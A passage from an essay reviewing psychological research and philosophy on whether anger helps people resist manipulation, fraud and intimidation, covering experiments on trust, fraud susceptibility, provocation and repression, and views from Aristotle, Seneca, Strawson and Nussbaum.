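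The anger also seems to come after the person has noticed the pressure. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, used Dillard and Shen's questions, which ask about anger separately from whether the message "tried to manipulate me" or "tried to make a decision for me". In reactance theory, the sense of threat triggers the anger, and *Narcissistic Self-Regulation and Norm Framing in Everyday Playground Encounters* cites recent meta-analyses that support this order. So reactance may help someone act on a suspicion, but it is poor evidence that anger helps people become suspicious.

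Reactance also does not depend on whether the message is true. The video in that trial encouraged people to eat less sugar, which is good advice. A pushy mechanic may be right about the brakes, and a customer who resists him because he is pushy could end up driving a dangerous car.

A skilled manipulator can avoid reactance or use it. Schumpe and Leander recommend that persuaders offer people another way to get what they want instead of telling them to stop doing something. They have good causes in mind, such as reducing support for political violence by offering thrill-seekers a peaceful but exciting form of protest. But a mechanic could similarly offer a customer a choice between a standard and a premium repair when she needs neither. Schumpe and Leander also mention research in which reactance made people more open to influence from peers who offered them a way to rebel. Someone selling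 a worthless investment might therefore attract buyers by saying that the banks don't want people to buy it.

### Anger and trust

Anger might also protect people by making them less trusting. Dunn and Schweitzer (2005) tested this in five experiments in *Feeling and Believing*. In the first, 120 people recruited at a train station wrote about things that made them angry, sad or happy, and answered questions about how much they trusted a coworker they didn't know well.

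Across the experiments, anger lowered trust, while happiness and gratitude raised it. Sadness and guilt are also unpleasant, but they had much less effect than anger. Dunn and Schweitzer think this is because anger involves blaming another person. Someone who is angry at one person can mistake that feeling for information about whoever she is judging. Guilt is directed at oneself, so it seems less relevant to whether a coworker is reliable.

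A less trusting person may be harder to swindle, but the participants in these experiments were not getting better at telling honest people from dishonest ones, because the coworkers had done nothing to cause their anger. A customer still angry about a parking ticket might distrust the second mechanic she asks for an opinion, and so lose her best way to check what the first one told her.

Anger stopped affecting trust when people were aware of what had caused it. It also didn't affect their trust in someone they knew very well, so it would probably offer little protection against a manipulative friend or relative.

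It is also unclear whether anger reduces trust at all. Myers and Tingley (2016) found that anxiety made people less trusting, while anger and guilt appeared to have no effect. They measured behavior, whereas Dunn and Schweitzer used questionnaires, so anger may change what people say about others more than how much they will risk by trusting them. Another study, described by the Center for Politics, found that people who had written about a time they were very angry were more likely to call the national government unresponsive, even if their anger wasn't about politics. This supports the idea that anger spreads to new targets, though this study, like Dunn and Schweitzer's, measured opinions rather than behavior.

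### Certain and careless

In *Portrait of The Angry Decision Maker*, Lerner and Tiedens (2006) offer an explanation of why anger spreads like this. Each emotion comes with a typical way of seeing a situation. An angry person feels sure about what happened, blames someone for it, and believes she can do something about it. A frightened person feels uncertain and less in control. These ways of seeing persist after the event that caused the emotion and affect how the person judges whatever comes next.

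The feeling of certainty that comes with anger matters most for manipulation, because people who already feel sure have less reason to check what they are told. Lerner and Tiedens review experiments in which angry participants relied more on stereotypes than sad ones. When someone tried to persuade them, angry participants paid little attention to the quality of the arguments and were more easily swayed by superficial facts about the speaker. Tiedens and Linton also changed how certain people felt without changing their emotions, and certainty alone led to less careful thinking. This makes it more likely that anger leaves people open to manipulation by making them feel certain.

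The effect of anger also depends on a message's content. DeSteno and colleagues had participants read a case for raising a city's sales tax. Some versions warned of sad consequences, such as suffering among infants with special needs, and others warned of infuriating ones, such as worse traffic. Angry participants found the infuriating arguments more convincing. If this happens outside the laboratory, angry people should also be easier to fool with a false story of an outrage, because it describes the kind of thing they now expect.

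Angry people are also optimistic about themselves. They rate themselves as less likely than average to divorce or have heart trouble, although chronically angry people are at greater risk of both. A customer who is confident that nobody can cheat her may not bother to call another garage.

Lerner and Tiedens suggest a possible exception in which angry people might think harder than sad people if they believed this would help put an injustice right. For example, a customer who suspects her mechanic of cheating her might keep checking the bill line by line because she is angry. The idea is plausible, but they present it as a possibility rather than a finding.

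### An experiment with misleading advertisements

In *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults*, Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues (2018) came closer to testing how emotion affects people's response to fraud. They had 116 people aged 65 to 85 and 115 aged 30 to 40 play a computer game that required pressing a key quickly to win money or avoid losing it.

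The researchers had rigged the game differently for three groups. The first group won about 5 dollars early in each round and then gradually lost money while hearing boos and buzzers, which was meant to create an unpleasant, agitated state like anger. The second group lost money early and then gradually won while hearing applause, which was meant to create excitement. The third group won or lost very little and heard no sounds. After each of the eight rounds, everyone saw an advertisement that American regulators had judged misleading.

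Participants in both agitated groups rated themselves more likely to buy the products than the calm group did. The difference was about half a point on a seven-point scale for both the unpleasant state (0.50) and excitement (0.49). Neither group found the advertisements more believable, however, so their emotions seem to have made them more willing to buy without convincing them. This is a problem for any defence that relies only on spotting false claims.

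These results come from 139 of the 231 participants, because the researchers analysed only those who had responded to the game as intended. In the losing group, 42 of 76 people became agitated enough to be included. In the calm group, the researchers kept people whose arousal hadn't risen much. The main comparison is therefore between people who got worked up and people who stayed calm, and the two groups may have differed in temperament before the game began. For example, people who are easily upset by booing may also be easily tempted by advertisements.

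The effect was weaker when Kircanski and colleagues included people who hadn't responded to the game. They take this as a sign that the emotion itself was responsible. They found no differences in age, education, cognitive ability or other baseline characteristics between people who responded and those who didn't, but the two groups may have differed in a relevant trait that the study didn't measure.

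*Heightened Emotional States Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older Adults*, an earlier report by Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues on the same 139 people, used only the first four rounds, when emotions were strongest. It found a significant effect in older adults but not in younger ones, which doesn't by itself show that the age groups differ. The published paper used all eight rounds and found no reliable difference between them. The unpleasant state raised older people's intention to buy by 0.63 points and younger people's by about 0.35, but that gap could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.50).

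The early report also called the losing group the "anger" group, but the published paper describes the group's state as negative arousal. Participants rated only how positive or negative they felt and how aroused they were, so some may have been anxious or disappointed rather than angry. They also spent no money, and the researchers told them to ignore what the products cost. The experiment is therefore modest evidence that agitation makes people easier to sell to, and weaker evidence that anger does.

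A survey of real fraud is consistent with this. In *A Moment's Notice*, Williams, Choi-Allum and colleagues (2022) compared 1,085 Americans who had lost money to a scam with others who hadn't. The victims reported stronger emotions during their encounters with fraudsters and about twice as many stressful events in their lives (4.0 compared with 1.9). But losing money may have made them remember the encounters as more emotional, and the survey doesn't show how many of them were angry.

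### Making an opponent angry

In the 2006 World Cup final, the Italian player Marco Materazzi made a crude remark about Zinedine Zidane's sister. Zidane headbutted him, the referee sent Zidane off, and Italy beat France. Uri Gneezy and Alex Imas named a study after the incident, *Materazzi effect and the strategic use of anger in competitive interactions* (2014). They wanted to know when anger makes people worse at competing and whether opponents exploit this.

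Live Science's *Getting Others Mad May Be a Winning Strategy* describes two contests. In one, 140 male students competed in pairs to squeeze a device as hard as they could, and whoever squeezed harder won $5. Between rounds, one man in each pair could make the other do up to 20 minutes of boring, unpaid office work, and earned 50 cents for every five minutes he assigned.

Men who learned just before the next round that they had to do the full 20 minutes squeezed harder. When they learned ten minutes earlier, the effect disappeared. A man who assigned his opponent the full 20 minutes lost an average of $1.45 by doing so, because the angry opponent was more likely to win.

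In the other contest, 120 male students fought duels on a computer. Players took turns, each time choosing to shoot or step closer. Stepping closer made a later shot more likely to hit, but it gave the opponent a chance to shoot first. Players who had just learned they had to do 20 minutes of work shot first 70% of the time, compared with 25% for those given less work. This time, assigning the full 20 minutes earned the provoker an average of 28 cents.

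The students seem to have anticipated this. In the duel, 63% assigned the full 20 minutes of work, compared with 45% in the strength contest, and only 6% assigned none, compared with 20%. They earned money for assigning work in both contests, so the difference between the two is better evidence than the high percentages that they wanted their opponents angry when anger would hurt them. According to Discover's *Angering Your Opponent Is a Good Strategy—Sometimes*, the researchers apparently didn't ask the students why, but Gneezy thought the strategy was probably subconscious.

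So the same anger helped men win one contest and lose the other. Resisting a manipulator is usually more like the duel, because it involves waiting, judging the situation and working out what the other person is planning.

Castagnetti and Proto (2020), in *Anger and Strategic Behavior*, tested this last ability directly. They had students play a game in groups of three. Each player chose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to 70% of the group's average won 10 pounds. A player who expects an average of 50 should choose about 35. If she expects the others to have thought of that too, she should choose 70% of 35, or about 25. If everyone follows this reasoning to its end, they all choose 0, so players who choose lower numbers tend to have thought further about what the others are thinking.

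Before the game, some of the 171 students wrote about events that had made them angry, while the rest wrote about ordinary things, such as how they spent their evenings. The angry students chose higher numbers and earned less. Castagnetti and Proto estimate that more of the angry students than the others chose without considering the other players' reasoning at all. In a second experiment with 180 students, sadness had no clear effect on the numbers they chose.

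A customer dealing with a manipulative mechanic has to reason in a similar way, asking why he is telling her this now and what he expects her to do in response. If anger makes her less likely to ask, he can plan several steps ahead of her.

Castagnetti and Proto point out that the same weakness could make anger useful in a conflict, because if angry people don't think about consequences, others have a reason to avoid provoking them. Frank made a similar argument. A customer's temper might discourage the mechanic from openly overcharging her but also make her easier to outwit. This would fit the experiments by van Dijk and colleagues, in which proposers who could lie chose to deceive angry responders.

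### Does it matter who the anger is aimed at?

One way to reconcile these findings is that anger protects people when it is caused by the manipulation and aimed at the manipulator, but helps the manipulator when it has an unrelated cause or is aimed at someone else. People who are angry at a pushy message argue with it. The people who became keener to buy misleading products were upset about a computer game, and the students who reasoned badly were thinking about old grievances.

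Anger at a third party should be especially useful to a manipulator. Suppose a caller who claims to work for a woman's bank tells her that a thief is emptying her account. She is furious with the thief but not with the caller, so she does what the caller asks. Her anger is integral, because it concerns the matter she is deciding, but it is directed at the wrong person. Dunn and Schweitzer's results suggest that it might not even make her warier of the caller, because incidental anger lowered trust only when people weren't thinking about its source, and the caller keeps reminding her of the thief.

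Lerner and Tiedens describe an experiment in which angry participants judged an unrelated defendant more harshly, but only if the person who had angered them had not been punished. People who have lost money to a fraudster who went unpunished may therefore be more willing than others to blame whomever the next fraudster accuses.

The duel is the main difficulty for this explanation. The men who shot too early were angry at the opponent who had assigned them the work, and he was responsible for it. Zidane was also angry at the right man. Their anger may not have been fully integral, since it was about office work and an insult rather than the duel or the match. But a manipulator can also choose a provocation that is part of the dispute. A landlord who wants a tenant to leave might keep ignoring her complaints about the heating until she loses her temper and gives notice. Her anger is about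 the flat and aimed at the person responsible, but it still leads her to do what he wants.

Whether anger protects the target therefore seems to depend more on what the manipulator needs the target to do than on whether the anger is aimed at the right person. Someone selling an unnecessary repair needs the customer to agree, and anger at him makes her more likely to refuse. Someone who benefits from a rash reply, an early shot or a resignation needs the target to act, and anger makes this more likely even if she blames the right person. Anger about something unrelated can also protect someone by accident. A man angry about his train may hang up on a fraudster, but he may also hang up on his real bank.

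This account fits the experiments, but none of them tested it. A direct test would have a salesperson lie to three groups of people: some angry with the salesperson, some angry about something else, and some calm. It would measure how many in each group noticed the lie and how many bought the product anyway. So far, most of the support for the idea that anger at a manipulator protects people comes from research on reactance, in which the pressure was usually obvious.

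### When nothing provokes anger

Much manipulation is subtle, and much of it is pleasant. Kircanski and colleagues mention an analysis of more than 100 letters from "Nigerian" email scams, which appealed to greed, guilt, lust and charity. *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults* lists tactics that include promises of high returns, official-looking logos, friendliness and small favours that people feel they should return. These tactics give targets little reason to be angry, at least until they have lost money.

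Favours may work partly because they make people grateful. Dunn and Schweitzer found that gratitude made people more trusting of others who had done nothing to earn it. *Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love* reports that gratitude also makes people more willing to take advice. A mechanic who tops up a customer's oil for free may find it easier to sell that customer new brakes.

Guilt prevents anger more directly. According to Lerner and Tiedens, people get angry when they hold someone else responsible for something bad and feel guilty when they hold themselves responsible. If the mechanic asks the customer how long she has been driving her children around on those brakes, he directs the blame at her. She may then pay the bill to make up for her carelessness, whereas she might have disputed it if she had blamed him.

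People also give money to liars whose pleas they believe, since they don't get angry about a lie they haven't noticed. In *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation*, participants judged whether people making emotional pleas were telling the truth, and could donate money to them. Both younger and older adults gave about 31 dollars to murderers who were lying. Older adults were more inclined to believe the pleas, and this inclination went along with larger donations.

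Being quick to anger also doesn't seem to guarantee that people will resist lies. The patients with ventromedial damage can be unusually irritable, yet they easily believed false advertisements.

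## Does anger help people and groups stand up to intimidation?

A person who is being intimidated needs something to stop her from giving in out of fear. She rarely needs anger to notice that something is wrong, because she usually knows she is being intimidated.

Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but they seem to push people's judgement of danger in opposite directions. Lerner and Keltner found in *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) that fearful people were pessimistic about risks and made cautious choices, while angry people were optimistic and made riskier ones. Angry people's risk estimates were closer to happy people's than to fearful people's. Lerner and Keltner traced the difference to the feelings of certainty and control that come with anger.

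A replication by Lu, Efendic and Feldman, *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, only partly confirmed this. It repeated three of the experiments with 780 Americans online. The predicted differences between emotions appeared for optimism overall and for good or ambiguous events, but not for bad events or for willingness to take risks. Intimidation depends on how people judge bad events and whether they are willing to take risks. If anger mainly makes people more hopeful about good things, it may do little to help a shopkeeper who is wondering whether a gang will burn down the shop.

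### Courage or misjudgement?

The attacks of 11 September 2001 allowed researchers to study the two emotions during a real scare. That November, they questioned 973 Americans aged 13 to 88 at home. Participants estimated the chance of eight events in the next 12 months (*Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*, Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003). Five involved terrorism, such as being hurt in an attack, and three were more ordinary dangers, such as other violent crime.

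In *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, Lerner and colleagues (2003) made some participants feel angrier about the September 11 attacks and others more afraid. They report that fear raised people's estimates of risk and made them plan more precautions, while anger did the opposite. The same differences appeared between people who were already angry and those who were already afraid. Men gave lower risk estimates than women, and differences in emotion explained 60 to 80% of that gap.

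In this case the angry people were probably more accurate. On average, people put their own chance of being directly affected by an attack within a year at 20%, and the average American's at 48%, according to The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003). For even the lower figure to be right, attacks would have to directly affect more than 50 million Americans in a year.

But anger hadn't made anyone better informed. Lerner and Tiedens note that making people angry about the attacks also changed how they judged their chance of catching the flu, which is unrelated to terrorism. Anger seems to lower people's estimates of risk whether or not those estimates were too high.

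Suppose a landlord threatens to evict a tenant if she reports him for a broken boiler. Reporting him would be worth 300 to her, and eviction would cost her 1,000, so she should report him if the chance he carries out the threat is below 30%. If the real chance is 10% but fear makes it feel like 40%, she stays quiet even though reporting him is the better choice. If anger lowers her estimate to 5%, she correctly reports him. But if the real chance is 60% and anger makes it feel like 20%, she reports him and loses 300 on average.

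Anger helps most against people who exaggerate what they can or will do, but it is dangerous when the threat is as serious as it looks. *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017) gives the example of the racing driver Jimmie Johnson, who got out of his wrecked car and walked past speeding cars to confront the driver who had caused the crash. NASCAR later made rules against this, but Johnson doubted that they would stop a driver who was really upset.

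A person can also judge the danger correctly and stand firm anyway, which is closer to what most people mean by courage. Studies that measure only estimates of risk, including the flu study, can't show whether anger leads people to do this.

### Resisting a repressive government

In *The Psychology of State Repression* (2018), Lauren Young tested how fear affected dissent among 671 opposition supporters in Zimbabwe, where the ruling party has often used violence against its opponents. She randomly assigned some to an exercise that made them mildly afraid and others to a neutral one. The frightened participants were much less willing to dissent, both in hypothetical questions and in a measure of actual behaviour.

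The exercise didn't make dissent more dangerous, so the fear itself must have held people back. A government may therefore be able to silence many people just by keeping them frightened. This supports the idea that intimidation works through fear, but it doesn't show that anger is the remedy, since reassurance might work as well.

In an experiment, a Zimbabwean opposition party randomly varied the emotional appeals it made to its supporters online. Angry appeals led to more participation in political discussions than enthusiastic ones, by 0.4 standard deviations. This suggests that anger adds something beyond excitement about a cause. But joining an online discussion is usually safer than marching past soldiers, though both carry risks in Zimbabwe.

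*Repression and Dissent in Moments of Uncertainty* (LeBas and Young, 2023) came closer to measuring how people respond to violence. LeBas and Young started interviewing Zimbabweans before the 2018 election and continued over encrypted phone calls until November, reaching between 219 and 242 people in each of five rounds. Two days after the vote, the army fired on unarmed protesters and bystanders in Harare and killed seven people. Arrests, beatings and abductions followed. Shortly after the election, 38% of respondents said they had seen or heard of threats or intimidation in their own community.

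Among people who didn't support the ruling party, learning of local repression raised stated willingness to protest by 0.54 points on a four-point scale. That is a large increase, since those who had seen neither repression nor dissent averaged 0.75. Learning of repression also made non-supporters less happy and somewhat angrier, although the increase in anger was only weakly significant (*p* < 0.1).

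These people became more willing to protest even though they thought repression was now more likely. If anger was the cause, it didn't work by making the danger seem smaller. This is some of the best evidence that anger can make people braver rather than just more optimistic.

But the study has several weaknesses. People didn't learn of repression at random, so those who did may have differed from those who didn't in ways the researchers couldn't measure. They also felt slightly warmer toward the opposition, so loyalty may have mattered as much as anger. The interviewers asked only about intentions, because asking who had protested could have put people in danger. Most participants were probably reacting to what had happened to others, and people who have been beaten themselves may be more frightened than angry.

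The increase was also gone by the next interview, about two to four weeks later, so a government that can wait a month may not need to worry much about this kind of anger. Zimbabwe's government stayed in power and kept repressing its opponents.

Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr give another reason why anger may be a fragile basis for resistance. They use a model to compare rebels who want a share of the spoils with rebels who act for psychological rewards, which could include the satisfaction of defying someone who wronged them. If 100 rebels would divide 10,000 after winning, each would get 100. If repression scares off half of them, the rest would get 200 each, which partly makes up for their lower chance of winning. For people who rebel for the satisfaction of it, the reward doesn't grow when others drop out, so repression works better on them. But they are also better able to turn an early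 failure into a later success.

Some movements try to keep anger going. *Myanmar's Anti-Military Rhetoric on Internet* (2026) describes angry posts about soldiers as a way of mobilising people against military rule. Some posts mock individual soldiers' misfortunes, and some argue that the soldiers deserve punishment for human rights violations. Such posts may help people keep resisting, but they also justify hatred. A movement that has taught its supporters to enjoy a soldier's suffering may struggle to persuade other soldiers to change sides.

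### A reputation for violence

All these people became angry after someone had already threatened or hurt them. A reputation for anger might prevent such threats, and people who can't rely on the police have the most to gain from that reputation.

Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argued in *Culture of Honor* (1996) that white men in the American South were more violent than those in the North because herders from the edges of Britain had settled much of the region. Animals are easier to steal than crops, and the nearest sheriff might be days away, so a reputation for answering even small insults with violence would have helped a herder deter thieves. Nisbett and Cohen thought that Southerners kept this attitude long after most of them had stopped keeping animals.

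Cohen, Nisbett and two colleagues had a man bump into male University of Michigan students in a corridor and call each one an obscene name. Students from the North took little notice, but those from the South were more upset, and their cortisol and testosterone levels rose more.

In another version, a very large man then walked straight at the student down a narrow corridor. Southerners who had just been insulted came within about three feet of him before stepping aside. Southerners who had not been insulted stepped aside at about nine feet, earlier than the Northerners did. This would fit the idea that people are careful to be polite where giving offence is dangerous.

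The experiments show that an insult makes some men more willing to risk a fight. They can't show whether this willingness stops thieves, because nobody in the corridor was trying to steal anything. The politeness is the closest they come to evidence of deterrence.

Researchers also dispute the historical explanation. In 2000, Chu, Rivera and Loftin re-examined homicide rates in herding and farming counties and found little evidence that herding explained the difference. Pauline Grosjean later found that Southern counties where more Scots-Irish herders had settled still had more homicides, but she didn't find this pattern outside the South, where institutions were stronger. If she is right, people stop relying on a reputation for violence once the law protects them well enough.

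The protection also carries serious risks. Nisbett and Cohen pointed out that white Southerners committed more killings in arguments, but not more during robberies and similar crimes. Many of those arguments were presumably over things worth far less than a herd. And once most men in a town have a reputation for violence, a newcomer has to react to smaller slights to stand out, so everyone may face more danger without their animals being any safer.

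### Anger between groups

Groups and countries face a similar problem, since they often misread each other. Schnakenberg and Wayne (2024), in *Anger and Political Conflict Dynamics*, built a model in which members of two groups take turns choosing to be conciliatory or aggressive. Hostile groups always choose aggression, while friendly groups prefer peace but don't want to be the only peaceful side. Neither group knows which kind the other is, and each can mistake a peaceful act for an attack, as when one country's routine military exercise looks like preparation for war.

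A group in this model gets angry when it sees an attack it didn't expect. The strength of its anger is

chance it had given to a peaceful outcome × chance that the attack was deliberate

If a group thought peace was 90% likely and is 80% sure that the attack was deliberate, its anger is 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). If it had thought peace was only 30% likely, its anger would be 0.24. Anger alone therefore can't keep a conflict going forever, because a group that expects constant attacks isn't disappointed by them. In a simpler version of the model, where groups get angry at every attack whatever they expected, the fighting can become permanent.

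When one group becomes quicker to anger, it attacks more often, but the other group becomes less likely to respond to an attack with more aggression. Schnakenberg and Wayne stress that the second group holds back because it has less reason to think its opponent is hostile, not because it is afraid.

Suppose a country thinks there is a 20% chance that its neighbour is hostile, and that a friendly neighbour would appear to attack 10% of the time, by mistake. After an apparent attack, the chance that the neighbour is hostile rises to 71%. If the country knows that a friendly neighbour would lash out or appear to attack 40% of the time, the chance rises to only 38%. The country is then more likely to try to calm things down, much as people forgive a rude remark from a friend they know to be short-tempered.

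Schnakenberg and Wayne's model implies that a friendly group faces more aggression overall if it becomes quicker to anger, although it would benefit if others merely believed it was hot-tempered. Their conclusion is therefore less favourable to anger than that of Battigalli and colleagues, in whose model a responder's temper never loses her money. The conclusions probably differ mainly because Battigalli and colleagues' players see exactly what the other has done and know how hot-tempered he is. Where people often mistake accidents for attacks, a temper will cause many unwanted fights.

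Groups can also get angrier at friends than at enemies. In a version of the model where groups know more about the past, a peaceful history raises expectations and makes the next disappointment worse. Schnakenberg and Wayne mention that German officials were outraged to learn of American spying on allies, which some called a betrayal. Compensation might help in such cases, even if it doesn't change what either side thinks of the other's motives, because it brings the outcome closer to what the injured side expected.

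### Revenge and nuclear weapons

Nuclear retaliation seems to be the clearest case in which anger could deter an attack. A country whose cities have been destroyed can't save them by destroying the attacker's, so its threat to retaliate could look like a bluff.

McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017), in *Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It*, argue that the human desire for revenge solves this problem. People expect the survivors of such an attack to want vengeance even if it achieves nothing, so they believe the threat. A potential attacker only has to imagine how angry the victims would be, so nobody has to be angry beforehand.

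The argument is plausible but hard to confirm from history, since leaders may have avoided nuclear war for many other reasons. Deterrence may also require very little anger. If an attacker would gain 1 from a strike when the target didn't retaliate and lose 100 when it did, a 1% chance of retaliation would be enough to make the strike a bad idea. Almost any country could seem that vengeful, so a leader with an especially violent temper would add little to deterrence.

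But such a leader might respond to a false alarm by starting the war that the threat was supposed to prevent. A desire for revenge deters only people who are thinking of attacking, so it can't stop a faulty radar from reporting missiles that don't exist. Revenge also requires knowing whom to punish, which may be difficult after an attack by a hidden group.

### When the attacker wants retaliation

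For *Threat Anxiety and Support of Anti Terrorism Policies*, Huddy, Feldman and colleagues (2005) surveyed Americans by telephone after 11 September. The minority who felt very anxious were less supportive of military action and more in favour of American isolationism, which the researchers thought would suit terrorists who want their victims to back down. People who saw a greater threat wanted retaliation more. The study measured anxiety and perceived threat rather than anger, but it suggests that frightening people can weaken their support for fighting back.

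Other attackers want their victims to hit back as hard as possible. *The Strategies of Terrorism* (Kydd and Walter, 2006) calls this strategy provocation. For example, rebels with little support might ambush soldiers near a village. The rebels lose if the army finds and arrests them. But if the army beats everyone in the village, people who never cared for the rebels may start to think the rebels were right about the army.

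The Zimbabwean interviews suggest that this could work, because repression made people who didn't support the government more willing to protest. But LeBas and Young caution that their results don't show whether people would take up arms. They also wouldn't expect the same reaction to extreme violence such as mass killing, so a brutal enough government might frighten more people than it angers.

Anger may also make overreaction more likely. ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003) reported that people who were mainly angry about 11 September supported tougher policies than people who were mainly afraid. Baruch Fischhoff, who led a follow-up study, warned in Medical News Today (2005) that people who let themselves become angry may overestimate the chance that anti-terror programmes will succeed. A tough policy isn't necessarily an overreaction, and none of these studies traced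 an attack through public anger and government policy to new recruits for the attackers. But a provocateur would hope for a public that wants a tough response and overestimates its chance of success.

Anger should therefore help a government resist attackers who want it to withdraw, but it should also help attackers who want the government to lash out. Both kinds of attacker may carry out the same attack, so the government has to work out what they want to respond well. Anger may make this harder, since angry people in Castagnetti and Proto's experiment were worse at thinking through what others were planning.

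## Can a person who never gets angry still defend themselves?

If anger makes it harder to work out what an attacker wants, people might be better off without it, as long as they could still stand up for themselves. Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about whether people can defend themselves without anger. They have also argued about the separate question of whether anger is the right response to a wrong. Anger might be a fitting response without protecting anyone, just as grief can be the right response to a death without doing the mourner any good.

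### Aristotle and Seneca

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle praised the good-tempered man, who gets angry at the right things, with the right people and for the right length of time. He wrote that a man who doesn't get angry when he should looks like a fool. Others assume he doesn't feel the injury and don't expect him to defend himself. Aristotle also called it slavish to put up with insults to oneself or one's friends.

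Aristotle placed good temper closer to too little anger than to too much, because a good-tempered man isn't vengeful and tends to make allowances. He also thought that bad-tempered people were more common than overly mild ones, and worse to live with. The word "slavish" also applied literally to slaves. Women and slaves had the most to resent, but Srinivasan (2018), in *The Aptness of Anger*, notes that the ancient Greeks agreed they shouldn't get angry, while disagreeing about whether free men ever should.

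Aristotle's remark is mainly about how a calm man appears to others. If people expect him not to defend himself, they may be more willing to mistreat him, even if he would in fact defend himself.

The Roman philosopher Seneca was sure that a person who never gets angry can still defend himself. He was a Stoic, and the Stoics thought people should rid themselves of passions such as anger. In *On Anger*, an imaginary opponent asks whether a good man should stay calm when someone murders his father. Seneca answers that the man will defend his father, or avenge him, because it is his duty. He adds that a hunter stands his ground when animals attack, though he isn't angry with them, and that gladiators protect themselves by skill and leave themselves open when they lose their tempers.

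Seneca also thought reason was more reliable than anger, which starts violently but soon fades. A furious ruler may execute two or three people and then lose interest in others who are just as guilty. Someone who reached a decision by reasoning has no such reason to abandon it. Seneca's example is the general Fabius, who saved Rome from Hannibal by delaying, which Seneca thought an angry man couldn't have done. The customer at the garage may need the same patience, because a complaint to a regulator can take months and her anger may fade within days.

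He then argued that if anger is stronger than reason, reason can't control it, and if anger is weaker, reason can achieve its ends without it. The second step doesn't follow. Suppose that refusing to pay the mechanic takes 10 units of resolve, and that the customer gets 8 from her judgement and 4 from anger. Her judgement is stronger than her anger, but she needs both to refuse.

Seneca says that anger can sometimes help sluggish and cowardly people, and that it makes people braver only if they would not have been brave without it. He meant this as an insult, but many people are timid in front of a loud mechanic. His argument shows at most that someone with enough courage doesn't need anger. The experiments on calm responders don't clearly favour either side. People on a sedative refused unfair offers less often, but students who had rethought an insult didn't reliably give in more.

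Part of the disagreement is about what the word "anger" means. Seneca quotes Aristotle as saying that anger should serve as a soldier and not as a general. Seneca replies that a passion which obeys orders isn't anger, because anger is by nature uncontrollable. But if anger is a hostile response to a perceived wrong, some of it can be controlled. Players in the experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues punished a grab much less often when punishing cost them more.

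### Is anger part of seeing a wrong?

Some modern philosophers think Seneca's calm defender lacks something more basic than courage. In the 1960s, P. F. Strawson distinguished two ways of regarding other people. In the participant stance, we treat them as responsible agents who owe us basic goodwill, and we resent them if they show us ill will. In the objective stance, we treat them as objects to manage, cure or train. Strawson called resentment and gratitude reactive attitudes because we feel them in response to the goodwill or ill will of people we hold responsible for what they do.

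Thomason, in *The Moral Necessity of Anger*, defends the "constitutive" view, which grew out of Strawson's work and holds that anger is part of recognising a wrong. Pettigrove (2021), in *Fitting Attitudes and Forgiveness*, quotes several philosophers who hold similar views, though he disagrees with them. Pamela Hieronymi compares someone who agrees she has been wronged but doesn't resent it to someone who agrees that a thing is dangerous but doesn't fear it. Jeffrie Murphy connected resentment to self-respect, writing in 1988 that not resenting a moral injury is "a failure to care about the moral value incarnate in my own person".

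If these philosophers are right, a customer who never got angry might know that the mechanic had broken his word without fully understanding that he had wronged her. On Murphy's version, she might also think she wasn't worth the trouble of a dispute. Either would make her easier to exploit.

Thomason argues that recognising a wrong requires only a liability to anger, meaning a disposition to feel it in suitable circumstances. This is her reply to the objection that people often judge acts to be wrong without feeling angry. She borrows a comparison with love from John Rawls. A man can love his wife without feeling joy every time she walks in, but if he were never liable to joy in her presence or sorrow in her absence, he wouldn't love her. Similarly, someone whose closest friend betrays her may be too stunned to feel angry and still recognise the betrayal.

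This reply saves the constitutive view but makes it less relevant to protection. If a woman can recognise a wrong without feeling angry at the time, a feeling of anger isn't what alerts her to it.

Critics also point to people who seem to have given up anger, such as Martin Luther King and Gandhi. Thomason doubts that King did, since he described nonviolence as "strongly aggressive spiritually". Even if he did, she argues, he was no longer making the same moral judgements as the rest of us. King said that his movement was attacking the forces of evil and not the people who happened to be doing evil. In her view, this plays down the wrongdoers' own agency, so he had partly left the participant stance.

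This makes the constitutive view hard to test, because its defenders can say that anyone who condemns an injustice calmly is judging something slightly different. It also matters little to someone who wants to know whether anger protects people. King recognised segregation as unjust and organised resistance to it. If he did this without anger, people can notice a wrong and hold firm without anger, however one describes his state of mind. Thomason could accept this, because her claim is that anger is morally necessary. She says that a person who became serene by ceasing to see anyone as a responsible agent would not be morally better for it, however happy she was.

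Bommarito (2017), in *Virtuous and Vicious Anger*, argues that anger reflects well on someone when it comes from caring about the right things, such as other people's rights. But another person can care just as much and not get angry, for reasons unrelated to her character. Pettigrove adds that a victim can respond to the same wrong in several fitting ways. She might see it as a cry for help and feel compassion, or remember doing the same thing to someone last week and feel chagrin. She can't feel all of these at once, so she hasn't necessarily failed if one is missing. Murphy later accepted that resentment may not be the only fitting response, though he remained suspicious of people who don't resent being wronged.

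The most plausible reading of the examples seems to be that a lack of anger is worrying when it is a sign that someone thinks too little of herself. But her low opinion of herself is what makes her easy to exploit, and a calm person may not think so little of herself.

### Anger without payback

Martha Nussbaum argues in *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016) that anger nearly always includes a wish for payback, and that this wish makes no sense. She calls it "magical thinking" to imagine that the offender's suffering will undo the harm. A victim who wants to humiliate the offender because he humiliated her may succeed, but she is treating an injustice as a contest over status.

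Nussbaum makes an exception for what she calls transition-anger, in which a person drops the wish for payback and asks what would do some good, such as preventing the wrong from happening again. The customer might ask for written quotes in future and tell the regulator about the garage. According to Boston Review's *Anger and the Politics of the Oppressed*, Nussbaum also accepts that oppressed people's ordinary anger signals that they recognise the wrong done to them, and that it can lead them to protest.

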